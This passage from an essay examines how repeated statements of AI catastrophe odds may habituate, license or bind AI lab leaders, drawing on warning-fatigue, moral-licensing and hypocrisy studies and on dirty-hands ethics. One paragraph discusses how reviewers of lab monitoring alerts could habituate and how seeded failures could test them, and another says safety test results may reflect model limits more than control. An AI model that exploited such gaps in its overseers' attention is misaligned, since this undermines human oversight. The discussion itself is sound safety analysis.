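| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salt | Share of its advice that was a false alarm | Freezing nights it missed | Average trust, advice only | Average trust, advice and probability |
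|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

False alarms did some harm. Students whose decision aid gave the most false alarms trusted the forecasts least and made the worst decisions. But moving the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, to decisions or to how closely students followed the advice. Lim and colleagues are therefore only half right to count the experiment as evidence against a false-alarm effect.

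Showing the probability worked better. With the aid set at 20%, the students' decisions cost an average of $1,050 a night without the probability and $991 with it. Perfect use of the aid would have cost $920, so showing the probability closed almost half the gap. Students who saw it also followed the advice more closely. It improved trust less than it improved decisions. Across all four thresholds, average trust rose from 2.49 to 2.74, still in the lower half of the scale.

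An earlier experiment in the thesis is less encouraging for people who warn of AI catastrophe. In that version of the game, salting was worthwhile once the chance of a freeze reached about 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast. They made worse decisions despite having better information, presumably because a 20% chance sounds like something that won't happen. Many of the odds of catastrophe that AI leaders give are in or near this range.

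LeClerc suggests that comparing a risk with its usual level may prompt more caution. He cites an estimate that about 1.25% of smokers get lung cancer, which sounds small on its own but is almost six times the rate for non-smokers. Comparing Hubinger's odds with Starr's limit for nuclear power works in a similar way. Such comparisons can also make people too cautious.

### Which findings apply to stated odds

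The students with the app store saw a warning about five times a day, while months can pass between Amodei's public statements of his 25% estimate. A response weakens most when repetition is frequent, and it recovers during pauses, so someone who reads about the odds a few times a year should habituate very little. A researcher whose colleagues discuss them every day is closer to the students' situation.

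Repetition may help at first. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* describes the leading theory in advertising research, which is that an advertisement works better over its first few showings, as people become familiar with it, and later becomes less effective. People who have heard the odds of catastrophe two or three times may still be at the stage where repetition helps.

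People could get used to stated odds of catastrophe quickly, because a percentage mentioned calmly on a conference stage is a weaker stimulus than a siren, and weak stimuli lose their effect sooner. But different people give different numbers for different disasters, and this variety could slow habituation. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic repeated an old warning in a new form and got a lively response. The new form may explain that response, but the resignation also carried new information, since people seldom leave a good job over a danger they don't believe in.

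A security warning requires an immediate decision, which researchers can count. Stated odds of catastrophe usually don't call for any particular action, so anyone who claims that listeners have habituated to them has to name some other response that has weakened, such as attention or dread. Tuning out the odds may be harmless for a listener who can do nothing about AI, but it is more worrying in someone who can delay a model. Even then, habituation may be specific to its setting, so a lab chief who sounds bored by the question in interviews might still be alert in a meeting about a release.

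Of the ways people get used to warnings, the cry-wolf effect should apply least to stated catastrophe odds, if people reason well. A tornado warning turns out true or false within hours, but a year without disaster is usually weak evidence against odds that cover decades.

People may treat stated odds as a false alarm when the event doesn't happen. In one survey that Lim and colleagues describe, most respondents counted any weather that didn't arrive as predicted as a false alarm, a looser definition than the official one. LeClerc's review also covers experiments in which people judged a rare event less likely after experiencing many trials where it mostly didn't happen than after reading a description of its odds. Someone who reads "20%" every year and is unharmed each time has both the description and the experience, and the experience may affect their judgment more.

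Stating a probability also probably doesn't protect an AI leader's credibility the way it protected that of the forecasts in the salt experiment. Those students learned each night whether the road had frozen, so over 60 nights they could see that the probabilities were useful. The forecasts also weren't meant to sell them anything. Nobody can check p(doom) this way, and many people who state it are raising money to build the technology. The finding that people do too little about a 20% risk may apply more readily to AI, though those students had also seen most such nights pass without a freeze.

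Within a lab, alerts from tests and monitoring are the closest match to security warnings. They come often and look alike, many turn out to be harmless, and each one needs a decision. Anthropic had Claude review the flagged transcripts in its second search for break-ins, but people who review smaller batches could habituate within days, as the participants in the scanner did. A lab could guard against this by varying how alerts look and by adding a few known failures to see whether anyone catches them.

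All of these experiments tested people who received warnings. A chief executive who states the odds is giving a warning, and repeating one may affect a person differently from hearing it many times.

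## What talking about a danger does to those who talk

People who speak up for a cause or admit a conflict of interest sometimes behave worse afterwards, as though speaking had earned them the right to. At other times they feel bound by what they said and change their behavior to match. If the first effect is stronger in AI leaders, those who state their odds of catastrophe will take more risks than those who keep quiet, but if the second is stronger, the talk makes everyone a little safer.

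### Warning as a licence

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment on how advisers behave when their clients learn of their conflicts of interest. Cain describes it at length in his doctoral dissertation of the same name. The 147 students who took part played either estimators, who guessed the value of jars of coins, or advisers, who helped them. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for an accurate guess. Advisers could examine the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

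Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. The rest earned more when the estimator guessed high, and in one group a bold note on the advice form disclosed this conflict of interest to the estimator. The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. Cain also paid advisers for accurate private estimates, to compare their advice with what they believed. Those with a hidden conflict added $3.32 to their own estimates, and those with a disclosed conflict added more than $7.

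Cain gives two explanations. An adviser who expects the estimator to discount the advice may exaggerate it to compensate. Or the adviser may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. The coin experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and Cain, Loewenstein and Moore later studied both in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

Reduced guilt is the more troubling possibility at an AI lab. A chief executive who has told the press that AI might kill everyone could feel that nobody can accuse him of hiding it, and that investors and customers have knowingly chosen the risk. But his warning is a much weaker excuse than the one in the experiment, because an estimator could ignore the advice, while most people can't opt out of extinction. The researchers also put the warning on the form for the advisers, and someone who chooses to give a warning in his own words may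 feel more committed by it.

Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether disclosure backfires. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that some researchers expect feedback, penalties and professional norms to limit the damage. Cain and Banker are not reassured, because they think disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious.

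### Moral licensing and its failed replications

Psychologists use "moral licensing" to mean feeling freer to act badly after doing or saying something good. In a 2001 experiment, participants who had picked a Black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a white applicant for another. Researchers have since reported similar effects for green shopping, charity and cheating. Warning the world about extinction seems like a good deed that might have the same effect.

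The evidence for licensing has weakened considerably. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, chose published experiments at random and repeated them online, aiming for samples 2.5 times as large. Of the 25 findings, 73% had originally shown licensing. In the repeats, 8% showed licensing, 20% showed the opposite (good behaviour followed by more good behaviour) and 72% showed no reliable effect. Many of the original experiments were too small to be informative, and the typical one had only an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the size found in the repeat.

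Estimates of moral licensing have also shrunk in meta-analyses, which pool many experiments. Donnelly and colleagues cite one from 2015 that put the effect at 0.31 standard deviations. But journals are more likely to publish positive results, and when *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* corrected for this by two methods, the estimates fell to −0.05 and 0.18.

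Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, suggest that online replications fail because nobody is watching the participants. They pooled 115 experiments and corrected for publication bias. The effect was −0.01 standard deviations when nobody could observe the participants and 0.51 when other people could, which is enough for the average licensed person to behave worse than about 70% of the comparison group. On their account, licensing is about reputation, since someone who has impressed other people can lapse in front of them and still be well thought of.

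If Rotella and colleagues are right, AI leaders, who state their odds of catastrophe on stage and in interviews, are more exposed to licensing than a volunteer filling in a form at home. But the comparison is between different experiments, and the ones with an audience may have differed in other ways. It is reasonable to worry about licensing in people who warn in public, but the evidence is too weak to presume it in any particular person.

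### Getting used to wrongdoing

Lab staff may hear from each other many times that their industry is gambling with everyone's lives, and repetition can soften moral judgment. In seven experiments with 3,301 participants, reported in *The Moral Repetition Effect*, Effron (2022) found that people judged a wrong less severely after repeatedly reading the same description of it.

Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, tested whether repetition makes wrongdoing seem less unethical outside the laboratory. For 15 days they texted 607 Americans headlines about corporate misconduct. The headlines they later tested were all false, such as one about a flight attendant slapping a crying baby. On the sixteenth day, participants rated how unethical the acts were from 0 to 100. Acts in new headlines averaged 80.85, and those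 in repeated headlines averaged 79.40. Participants also felt less angry about the repeated headlines, and in the researchers' statistical model this reduced anger accounted for about two-thirds of the difference in ratings.

The effect is small, and each repetition adds less to it. In the fitted curve, each doubling of the number of views lowers the rating by about 0.55 points, so someone who has seen a headline 16 times rates the act about 2.2 points lower than someone seeing it for the first time. Even if the curve held for a thousand views, which is far beyond the data, the rating would fall only from about 81 to 75. A drop that small would not make someone who thinks it monstrous to gamble with human survival approve of it.

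Repetition also made the false headlines more believable, raising their average truth rating from 47.33 to 51.12 out of 100. If repeating catastrophe odds has the same effects, people in a lab could become more convinced that AI might kill everyone but slightly less troubled by it.

Other people's outrage may stop repetition from softening moral judgments. In *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, Brady and Effron (2025) told participants that each repeated wrong had drawn over a million negative reactions. Participants' feelings still faded, but their judgments no longer became more lenient. Having an audience does not seem to be enough on its own. In an experiment in the paper's online supplement, some participants imagined that friends and coworkers would see their ratings, and repetition softened their judgments at least as much as it did those of participants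 who expected privacy.

All of these participants were judging strangers, but Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016), in *The brain adapts to dishonesty*, studied people's own misconduct. Participants advised a partner about the contents of a jar, and in some versions of the task they gained by misleading the partner. According to PBS NewsHour's *Telling a lie makes way for the brain to keep lying* (2016), their lies grew over 60 rounds when they themselves benefited, but stayed about the same size when only the partner did. Activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, faded as people kept lying, and a larger drop predicted a bigger lie next time. In a commentary, Engelmann and Fehr (2016) argue that neither the passage of time nor growing used to the money can explain the fading, partly because the researchers had varied the payouts at random.

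The finding is good evidence that self-serving lies can escalate, but people who state the odds of catastrophe are usually being candid. It would apply more directly to an executive who makes each safety report a little more misleading than the last. A leader who sincerely thinks that building AI is right has no guilt to get used to, so the finding would not apply to him.

### When people live up to their words

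Other psychologists have used hypocrisy to improve behaviour. In *Inducing Hypocrisy as a Means of Encouraging Young Adults to Use Condoms* (1994), Jeff Stone and colleagues had students record a talk urging teenagers to practise safe sex. Some of the speakers also had to recall times when they had not used condoms themselves. Every student could then buy condoms cheaply. Among those who had given the talk and recalled their lapses, 83% bought some, compared with 33% of those who had only given the talk. Students who had only given the talk were no more likely to buy condoms than students who had given no talk, which is discouraging for anyone who expects a lab's public warnings to restrain the lab itself.

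The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of noticing that one's conduct contradicts one's beliefs. Changing the conduct relieves it. *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* (Priolo, Pelt and colleagues, 2019) pooled 38 studies and found that inducing hypocrisy changes both intentions and behaviour. But too few of the studies had measured discomfort to confirm the explanation, and recalling past lapses seemed able to change behaviour even without advocacy. If so, the reminder may affect behaviour more than the advocacy does.

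The method can also backfire. In *The Hypocrisy Trap*, Hallsworth (2025) describes shoppers in Paris who signed a poster against plastic bags. Those who then had to recall using plastic bags took more of them at the checkout than those who had only signed. He advises making the advocacy public but the reminder private and friendly, because people tend to defend themselves when others expose them in public. He writes that guilt leads people to change, while shame leads them to make excuses. *The Double-Edged Sword of Ethical Nudges*, a field experiment with 1,377 consumers, likewise found that whether a reminder of people's hypocrisy worked depended partly on whether they had spoken publicly or privately.

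The effect may also be brief. In a study in Vietnam that Hallsworth describes, children watched a video about sugar, recorded a summary of its message for other schools, and then chose a milk drink. They were less likely to choose sweetened milk than children who had watched a video about transport, but the effect was weaker when they spent 15 minutes filling in a questionnaire before choosing. A lab may decide whether to release a model months after its chief executive's last interview about extinction, and any effect of the interview may have faded by then.

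### What makes a warning bind

Licensing experiments and hypocrisy experiments can both begin with someone saying or doing a good thing, yet they lead to opposite predictions. This is probably largely because, in the hypocrisy experiments, somebody confronts the speaker with the gap between their words and conduct, and the speaker can easily close it, for example by buying a condom or refusing a bag. This explanation is inferred from comparing separate experiments, and Donnelly and colleagues caution that psychologists don't understand well when each effect occurs. They also cite a study in which good deeds that required no sacrifice led to licensing, while those that did require one led to more good behaviour. By that standard, resigning should have committed Coxon more firmly than giving an interview commits a chief executive.

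People often confront AI leaders, but much of this happens in public, which invites the leaders to defend themselves. Musk's jibe about selling shares in a company that might destroy humanity was unlikely to make anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic reconsider. A colleague would have a better chance by asking in private, "You said 20% in the spring, so what have we done differently since?"

Even then, the speaker has to agree that his actions don't match his warnings. Someone who thinks, as Amodei does, that a careful lab can reduce the danger sees no contradiction between warning about AI and building it. He may be right, in which case there is no hypocrisy to correct. But someone who had merely talked himself into this belief would feel just as consistent, so feeling consistent doesn't prove that he is right.

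An easy remedy is harder to provide for an AI lab, because a lab that stops alone may lose its customers, its staff and its place in the race. In a later experiment, published in 1997, Stone and colleagues made students feel hypocritical about condom use. When the students' only option was to donate to a homeless project, most did. When they could also buy condoms, most bought condoms and few donated. People apparently prefer to fix the actual problem, but will settle for another good deed if that is all they can do.

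A lab's substitutes for slowing down include funding safety research and publishing essays about risk. Unlike the donation, these may reduce the danger that prompted the discomfort. But they would relieve the discomfort even if they didn't reduce the danger, so relief doesn't show that they worked. With an industry-wide limit on capabilities, each lab would lose less by holding back, so leaders should be more likely to act on their own warnings.

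Leaders can also avoid confrontation by getting in first. Hallsworth calls a person who volunteers his own inconsistency an "honest hypocrite", and reports that others judge such people less harshly than hypocrites who get caught. He adds that this works only if the speaker seems to regret the inconsistency and to want to fix it. An executive who says he wishes the race were slower may well mean it. But the admission also makes it harder for anyone to press him, since he has already conceded the point. (Whether such a confession counts for anything morally is a separate question.)

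### Why large numbers leave people cold

How a group talks can also affect what its members feel. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of Hiroshima in 1962. Many told him that they had soon stopped feeling anything amid the dead and dying, although they knew what was happening around them. He called this psychic numbing, and later argued that people who make or plan to use nuclear weapons numb themselves in a similar way to the prospect of mass death. Although numbing protected the survivors, it removes one reason for a planner to stop.

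The psychologist Paul Slovic uses the term for a more ordinary failure, in which feeling does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. In an experiment he published with Deborah Small and George Loewenstein in 2007, people who had just earned $5 could give some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about one hungry girl gave $2.38 on average, those who read statistics about millions of people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have weakened the effect of the girl's story.

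The numbing Slovic describes differs from habituation because it can happen the first time someone hears a number. A 10% chance that everyone dies means about 800 million expected deaths, and nobody can feel an emotion in proportion to that. A new employee may shrug at a colleague's 10% estimate before having had time to get used to it.

### The speech of people who work on nuclear weapons

Carol Cohn, who studies gender and war, spent a year among American nuclear strategists in the mid-1980s and described their speech in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987). They called the killing of civilians "collateral damage" and an attack on cities a "countervalue" attack. Cohn learned this language so that she could argue with them. She found it fun to speak, and the more she spoke it, the less nuclear war frightened her. But she could no longer say what she wanted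 to say, because the vocabulary dealt with weapons and their survival and had hardly any words for what happens to people. When she used ordinary English, the strategists treated her as naive.

Part of her explanation is that the language puts its speakers in the position of those who use the weapons. Thinking about what to do next, as strategists do, is less frightening than thinking about being bombed, as victims do. Her evidence is mainly observation, including of herself, and she arrived as a critic. But it is unusually relevant here because she spoke the language herself and noticed her own fear fading while she still believed the danger was real.

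Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist and former antinuclear activist, studied the scientists who designed nuclear weapons at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), he reports that most of them believed they built weapons so that nobody would ever use them. New recruits learned this view from their colleagues along with the physics. Successful nuclear tests strengthened it, because each time the scientists again saw a terrible device behave as they had calculated.

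Gusterson doubted that the scientists were suppressing a fear that any normal person would feel. He argued that antinuclear activists had learned to be afraid, just as the scientists had learned to feel safe, and that each group thought the other's feelings were unhealthy. If he is right, calm in a laboratory is not enough to prove numbing, and critics still have to show that the danger warrants more alarm. But his account also shows how a workplace can produce calm whether or not it is justified. A run of successful safety tests could give AI researchers the same feeling of mastery, and METR's reviews suggest that good results may come more from a model's limitations than from anyone's control over it.

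### Small talk about doom

By the end of 2023, p(doom) had become a common icebreaker among technology workers in San Francisco, according to Kevin Roose of The New York Times. Like the strategists' talk, asking for someone's number at a party is quick and a little funny, and it shows that the speaker belongs. The number sounds exact, but "doom" is vague and faintly comic, so a person can say "mine's about 15" without picturing anyone's death. Axios calls the word a catch-all for both terrorists with AI-designed weapons and machines that escape human control.

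People inside the labs also use more serious phrases. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Coxon told WIRED his colleagues described the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity". The phrase is explicit about whose future is at stake. But "crunch time" means the last stretch before a deadline or the end of a close game, when everyone is supposed to work harder. Like the language of Cohn's strategists, it puts the speakers in the role of the people who act. Someone who thinks in these terms will more easily consider staying late than stopping. One phrase, passed on by a man who had just resigned, can't show how most staff think, and some of those who use it may be working late on safety.

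Defenders of p(doom) can reply that a plain number keeps the danger in view better than a euphemism does. The comparison with nuclear strategy partly supports them. Cohn's strategists used a vocabulary that left out the dead, whereas Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and gave a figure and a time frame. Others can compare his figure with the risks they accept from a reactor, or ask him next year whether it has changed. They can't do either with "collateral damage" or with Ibrahim's "It's not zero". The number can also still frighten people. Axios reports that Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views and that panic spread online as people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction.

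But nuclear strategists also used plain numbers. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn printed a table that listed possible American deaths, from 2 million to 160 million, beside the years the economy would need to recover. Critics found the table chilling because Kahn treated the dead as one more quantity to plan around. Slovic's results also suggest that people can give an honest estimate in numbers without feeling anything about it.

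On balance, it is better for people at the labs to give numbers than to stay silent or use euphemisms, because lowered estimates and loosened standards are easier to catch when figures are on record. The shorthand "my p(doom) is 10" is harder to defend, because "I think there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years" takes only a few seconds longer to say and tells the listener what would happen and by when.

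## Dirty hands and what they do to a leader over time

A lab chief who warns that AI might kill everyone, says she regrets the race and keeps building it is making a moral claim as well as a forecast. She implies that the work endangers people who never agreed to it, but is still better than not doing it. If she is right, she has dirty hands. The American political theorist Michael Walzer took the term from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre in *Political Action* (1973), where he asked how people should regard a politician in that position. The charge of numbing adds the worry that people who keep doing wrong for good reasons will stop minding and eventually do wrong for bad ones.

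### Two politicians who do wrong

In Walzer's first example, an honest candidate can win an important election only by making a deal with a corrupt local party boss over contracts to build schools. The candidate hates the idea and won't even work out how much the deal would help his campaign. Walzer thinks that if enough depends on the election, the candidate's supporters will hope he makes the deal. They also want him to make it, rather than someone who would have no qualms about it.

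In the second example, a politician wins office by promising to end a colonial war. He goes to the colony's capital to negotiate and learns that rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, set to explode within 24 hours. His officials are holding a rebel leader who probably knows where the bombs are, and they ask for permission to torture him. The politician orders the torture, even though he angrily condemned torture throughout his campaign and still believes it is always wrong.

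Walzer holds that both men do what they ought to do and become guilty by doing it. A soldier may be sad about killing in a just war without thinking that he has done wrong. But this politician has committed a moral crime, and if he is a good man he will know that he is guilty, not only feel bad.

Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, would say that a leader who orders torture is innocent if it prevents enough suffering. They can still explain his guilt as a useful feeling, since people who feel guilty about breaking moral rules will be more reluctant to break them. Walzer replies that anyone who accepts this explanation will stop feeling guilty, because he will no longer believe he did anything wrong. By the same reasoning, a lab that persuaded its staff they were doing nothing wrong could not also rely on their guilt to keep them careful.

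Walzer also describes how people defend themselves after breaking a rule for a good reason. They rarely sound proud, and they offer both excuses, which admit a fault, and justifications, which deny it. Hamlet does both when he tells his mother that he must be cruel only to be kind, because he calls his act cruel while expecting good to come of it.

Some philosophers think this is confused. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, C. A. J. Coady describes Kai Nielsen's objection that the politician should choose the lesser evil and that feeling guilty is different from being guilty. Absolutists, who think nothing could justify torture, say he should refuse and keep his hands clean.

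Perhaps the best reply is in *Politics and Moral Character* (1978), by the British philosopher Bernard Williams, which considers the victims. If you break a promise to a friend to save a drowning child, your friend has no complaint once you explain. But someone whom a politician has lied to or bullied for a good cause can understand the whole explanation and still rightly say that the politician wronged him. Williams calls what is left a moral remainder. It may be guilt, a debt or a duty of repair, and it stays with the person who acted even though the act was right.

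### What each tradition asks of the guilty

Walzer compares three traditions. The first is that of Niccolò Machiavelli, who wrote about power in Renaissance Italy and judges a leader only by success. In his view, a good man who wants to found or reform a state has to learn how not to be good. Such a man wins glory if he lies and kills effectively, but gets no credit for good intentions if he does it badly. Machiavelli doesn't say what the man should feel about what he has done or what penalty he should face for it.

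The German sociologist Max Weber wants a politician who uses violence to know that he will lose his soul, accept the loss and suffer for it for the rest of his life. Walzer admires this figure but also distrusts him, because "he himself fixes the price he pays" and nobody else can check how much he suffers.

Albert Camus calls for a penalty imposed by other people. In his play *The Just Assassins*, Russian revolutionaries kill for their cause and then go willingly to their execution, which they believe atones for the killing. Walzer finds Camus extreme but likes this model best, because people have to look closely at a crime to work out a fitting punishment. He compares the assassins with people who break a law on principle and accept the sentence. But the state punishes people who break its laws, while hardly anyone punishes a politician who breaks a moral rule for reasons of state.

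### Where the worry about corruption comes from

None of this yet shows that doing justified wrongs makes people worse. Walzer hints at this in his essay but doesn't argue for it. He observes that the people who act in our name "seem to become killers too quickly and too easily". His candidate may fear that the deal will corrupt him. Because politicians can never be certain that a wrong is necessary, Walzer doesn't want them to override moral rules "too quickly or too often".

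Walzer says little about leaders who no longer feel that they have done wrong. He writes that a man who was a politician and nothing else would pretend that his hands were clean. He also writes, "We don't want to be ruled by men who have lost their souls." This is part of his criticism of Weber, and the man he has in mind suffers without end, though out of context the line sounds like a warning against numbness. Walzer wants that man to have some hope of becoming clean again.

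His later work describes a leader who would have little chance to get used to wrongdoing. In a passage from 2004, which Nick and de Wijze (2023) quote in *50 Years of Dirty Hands*, a morally strong leader knows why it is wrong to kill the innocent and "refuses again and again, until the heavens are about to fall". A lab chief is in a different position because she approves one model after another.

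Williams comes closer to an argument. He thinks that only politicians who are reluctant to do disagreeable things when they are necessary have much chance of avoiding them when they are not. A habit of reluctance, he writes, is "an essential obstacle against the happy acceptance of the intolerable". He worries that politics attracts and promotes people who never had this habit. The full argument also needs the premise that the habit wears out with use, which Williams doesn't state and Walzer doesn't defend.

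1. Only people who are reluctant to do wrong when it is necessary will refrain when it is not.
2. Doing necessary wrongs again and again wears this reluctance down.
3. So necessary wrongs lead to unnecessary ones.

### Whether reluctance holds people back

Williams gives two reasons for the first premise. One is that nobody has a talent for always getting such decisions right. People judge partly by what troubles them, and a group's shared feelings determine which objections its members can usefully raise. He quotes a remark attributed to the economist John Maynard Keynes about an American official who had his ear so close to the ground that he couldn't hear what an upright man said. Likewise, if a bad test result troubles nobody in a release meeting, an engineer would find it hard to argue that the result should stop the launch. Williams's other reason is that reluctance is the correct response,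 because a necessary wrong is still a wrong and someone who feels no disquiet has missed that.

Reluctance is not enough by itself, though. *Seductions of Power* (Hall, 2026) quotes the writer Ariel Dorfman, who observed that torturers generally see themselves as patriots who endure some sleepless nights to protect everyone else. They feel something like reluctance and carry on anyway. A leader's visible distress is therefore poor evidence that she will refuse next time. This is consistent with Williams, who says only that people need reluctance.

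Coady raises a different problem: much of what makes politicians uneasy isn't wrong. A leader may find it painful to have to give a ministry to a coalition partner when a trusted colleague is better qualified, but Coady doubts that the choice is immoral. A politician who minds such choices less after ten years may simply have learned to tell painful choices from immoral ones.

Demetris Tillyris, a political theorist, rejects the ideal behind the premise. As Nick and de Wijze explain his view, wrongdoing is a constant part of politics rather than something confined to emergencies. Politicians can't recover their innocence after each lapse, so they have to get used to doing wrong and develop lasting dispositions that would be vices elsewhere. On this view, a minister who agonized over every half-truth would be bad at the job.

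This is plausible for half-truths. But defenders of such political virtues also want politicians to stay aware of the moral harm they do, which requires leaders who still recognize that harm after they have stopped feeling bad about it. Some people may be able to do this. The stakes also matter. A lab chief who has grown comfortable with hard bargaining may be a good executive, but it doesn't follow that she should grow comfortable with a 10% chance of killing everyone.

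Whether a lab chief has become hardened matters least where someone else can overrule her. A regulator with the power to block her next model could still make her stop, but if the decision is hers alone, more depends on her own reluctance to go ahead.

### Whether repetition wears it down

The experiments on dishonesty and repeated wrongdoing give the second premise some support, but they did not test people who did something they thought both wrong and necessary. Observing leaders won't easily settle the question either. If an organization's leaders seem callous, they may have hardened over the years, or the people who minded doing wrong may have left or missed promotion, as Williams would expect. Term limits would help if leaders harden, but not if the organization selects for callousness, because the next leader would be no better.

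Stephen de Wijze's work on guilt suggests that repeated wrongdoing need not harden a person. He argues that regret is too weak a response to a serious moral violation, while ordinary remorse implies that the act was unjustified. He proposes "tragic remorse", which a good person feels when other people's evil has made it necessary for her to violate a value she cherishes. According to Nick and de Wijze, it urges her to justify herself to the people concerned and to repair the harm as far as she can. If a leader did both after every wrong, the fifth would be as much trouble to her as the first, and her reluctance might survive. Feeling the remorse would not protect her reluctance in this way if she had nobody to answer to and nothing to repair.

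Too much guilt may also corrupt people. Nick and de Wijze describe research on moral injury, in which people who did wrong in the course of their duties feel that they can no longer be good people. Someone who feels this way may see little reason to avoid further wrongdoing. This is a practical argument for Walzer's view that the guilt should have a limit, because a leader who can become good again still has a reason to act well.

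Coady distrusts any plea of necessity that keeps recurring. A politician who inherits an unjust war may have to continue it for a while to end it safely. But she has a duty to change whatever led to it, such as colonial policies, alliances or belligerent officials. If she doesn't try, her plea of necessity "should ring hollow". By this standard, a lab chief who blames the race for the risks of her fifth model should be able to say what she has done since the fourth to slow the race down. Outsiders can check those actions much more easily than her feelings.

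The argument is therefore strongest against leaders who make the final decision, answer to nobody afterwards and leave the circumstances unchanged. For other leaders, the second premise may well be false.

### "Someone worse would build it"

A person has dirty hands only if the wrong she did was the right thing to do. Walzer makes his examples meet this condition by supposing that the election matters and that the prisoner probably knows where the bombs are. To justify building powerful AI, a lab leader usually needs the premise that if she doesn't, someone less careful will. Anthropic relied on a version of this premise when it dropped its promise to pause. Walzer reports the same reasoning among politicians, who might like to behave better but find that "it is the others who set the terms of the competition".

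A leader who is more careful than her rivals can still make disaster more likely by joining them, if her lab raises the chance that powerful AI gets built. Suppose, with invented numbers, that powerful AI has a 15% chance of causing disaster if only careless labs build it and a 12% chance if a careful lab joins them. If the careless labs were certain to build it without her, joining would cut the risk from 15% to 12%. But suppose they had only a 70% chance of succeeding without her lab to compete with and copy, and her joining makes success certain. The risk is then 10.5% (70% of 15%) if she stays out and 12% if she joins. On these figures, joining lowers the risk only if the others had more than an 80% chance of succeeding anyway.

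Williams was wary of the similar argument that one can do more good by working from within. He wrote that it had kept "many queasy people tied to many appalling ventures" for remarkably long periods. He also thought that refusing to do something is not necessarily objectionable, even when you know someone else will do it.

Coady discusses a close parallel from the ethics of war, the philosopher Victor Tadros's defense of joining a war one knows to be unjust to make sure one's own side fights with more restraint. Coady answers that a single soldier, especially one under orders, could hardly hope to restrain an army enough to make up for the wrongs he would have to commit or condone. The objection also applies to a junior researcher who joins a reckless lab to make it safer. A chief executive has a better case because she gives the orders, although investors and competitors limit what she can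 order.

Hall doubts that leaders can judge such cases well. He draws on Weber's point that power is intoxicating and lets people feel they have a hand on the wheel of history, and on the political theorist Judith Shklar's point that rulers have often called their own wilfulness necessity. He also finds the theory of dirty hands seductive because it portrays leaders who do wrong as martyrs who ruin themselves for everyone else. He argues that a responsible leader should be extremely hard to persuade that any particular wrong is necessary.

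Hall is writing about politicians who order violence, but his warning applies at least as well to the founder of an AI company. If she accepts the premise about rivals, she can believe the world needs her to do what will also make her rich and powerful. The premise may still be true, and some rivals surely are less careful. But her confidence in the premise is weak evidence for it, so people who gain nothing from the answer should check it.

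A founder also has to justify entering the AI race. Giorgini (2023), in *Machiavellian Variations, or When Moral Convictions and Political Duties Collide*, argues that politicians can't avoid dirty hands, because they are responsible for the final decisions, and that people who want clean hands should therefore stay out of politics. Founders could likewise have stayed out of AI. Unlike Walzer's politicians, who are elected and owe their voters protection, lab heads were not elected.

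Coady notes that Walzer later set a much stricter standard, allowing dirty hands only when a community faces something like its own death. A commercial reason for building AI could never meet that standard. The premise about rivals might, but oddly, because the leader would be risking the same catastrophe she hoped to prevent.

If the premise is false, the leader is simply doing wrong and does not have dirty hands in Walzer's sense. She is endangering people without a good enough reason, and she should respond to her guilt by stopping. If she believed the premise on good evidence, she has an excuse, and her regret and candour may make her easier to forgive, but they don't make what she did necessary.

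### A risk instead of a victim

Even if the premise is true, it is hard to say exactly what wrong the lab chief commits. The tortured prisoner is injured at a definite time, whereas a lab chief imposes a chance of death on everyone, and nobody may ever come to harm.

Walzer attributes to the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty the view that a leader's guilt comes from not knowing how things will turn out, and goes away if they turn out well. Walzer rejects this view, arguing that a good result usually has many causes besides the leader's act and that history can't absolve anyone. He adds that "the anxiety of the gambler is of no great moral interest". A lab chief who puts the chance of disaster at 20% and lies awake over it may only be afraid of losing the bet, whereas guilt would be about her decision to bet other people's lives.

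The alternative is that imposing a grave risk is itself wrong. Someone who points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger has wronged him even if the gun doesn't fire. The risk has to be large or the reason for it poor, since every driver puts strangers at some risk and nobody thinks all drivers have dirty hands. A stated chance of catastrophe of 10% or more is a large risk.

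But the premise about rivals is a problem here too. If a careful lab has lowered everyone's risk from 15% to 12%, people are safer than they would have been without it, and they can hardly complain that its leader has put them in danger. On this reasoning, she would not have dirty hands and would have nothing to confess.

A man might accept that a lab chief had made him less likely to die and still object that nobody had asked him. Walzer makes a similar point about politicians who take chances for the public's good, saying that the adventure is theirs and not always the public's. By Williams's standard, a leader who couldn't understand the man's objection would already be a cause for concern.

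### Two leaders with the same odds

Two hypothetical lab chiefs, Ruth and Clara, both put the odds of catastrophe at 15%. Both sincerely say they wish the race were slower, but they keep building because they think someone worse would take their place. Clara has also said that if independent testers judge two of her models in a row to be less safe than her closest rival's, she will stop training models until the testers change their minds. Ruth says she would stop if she became convinced she was doing more harm than good.

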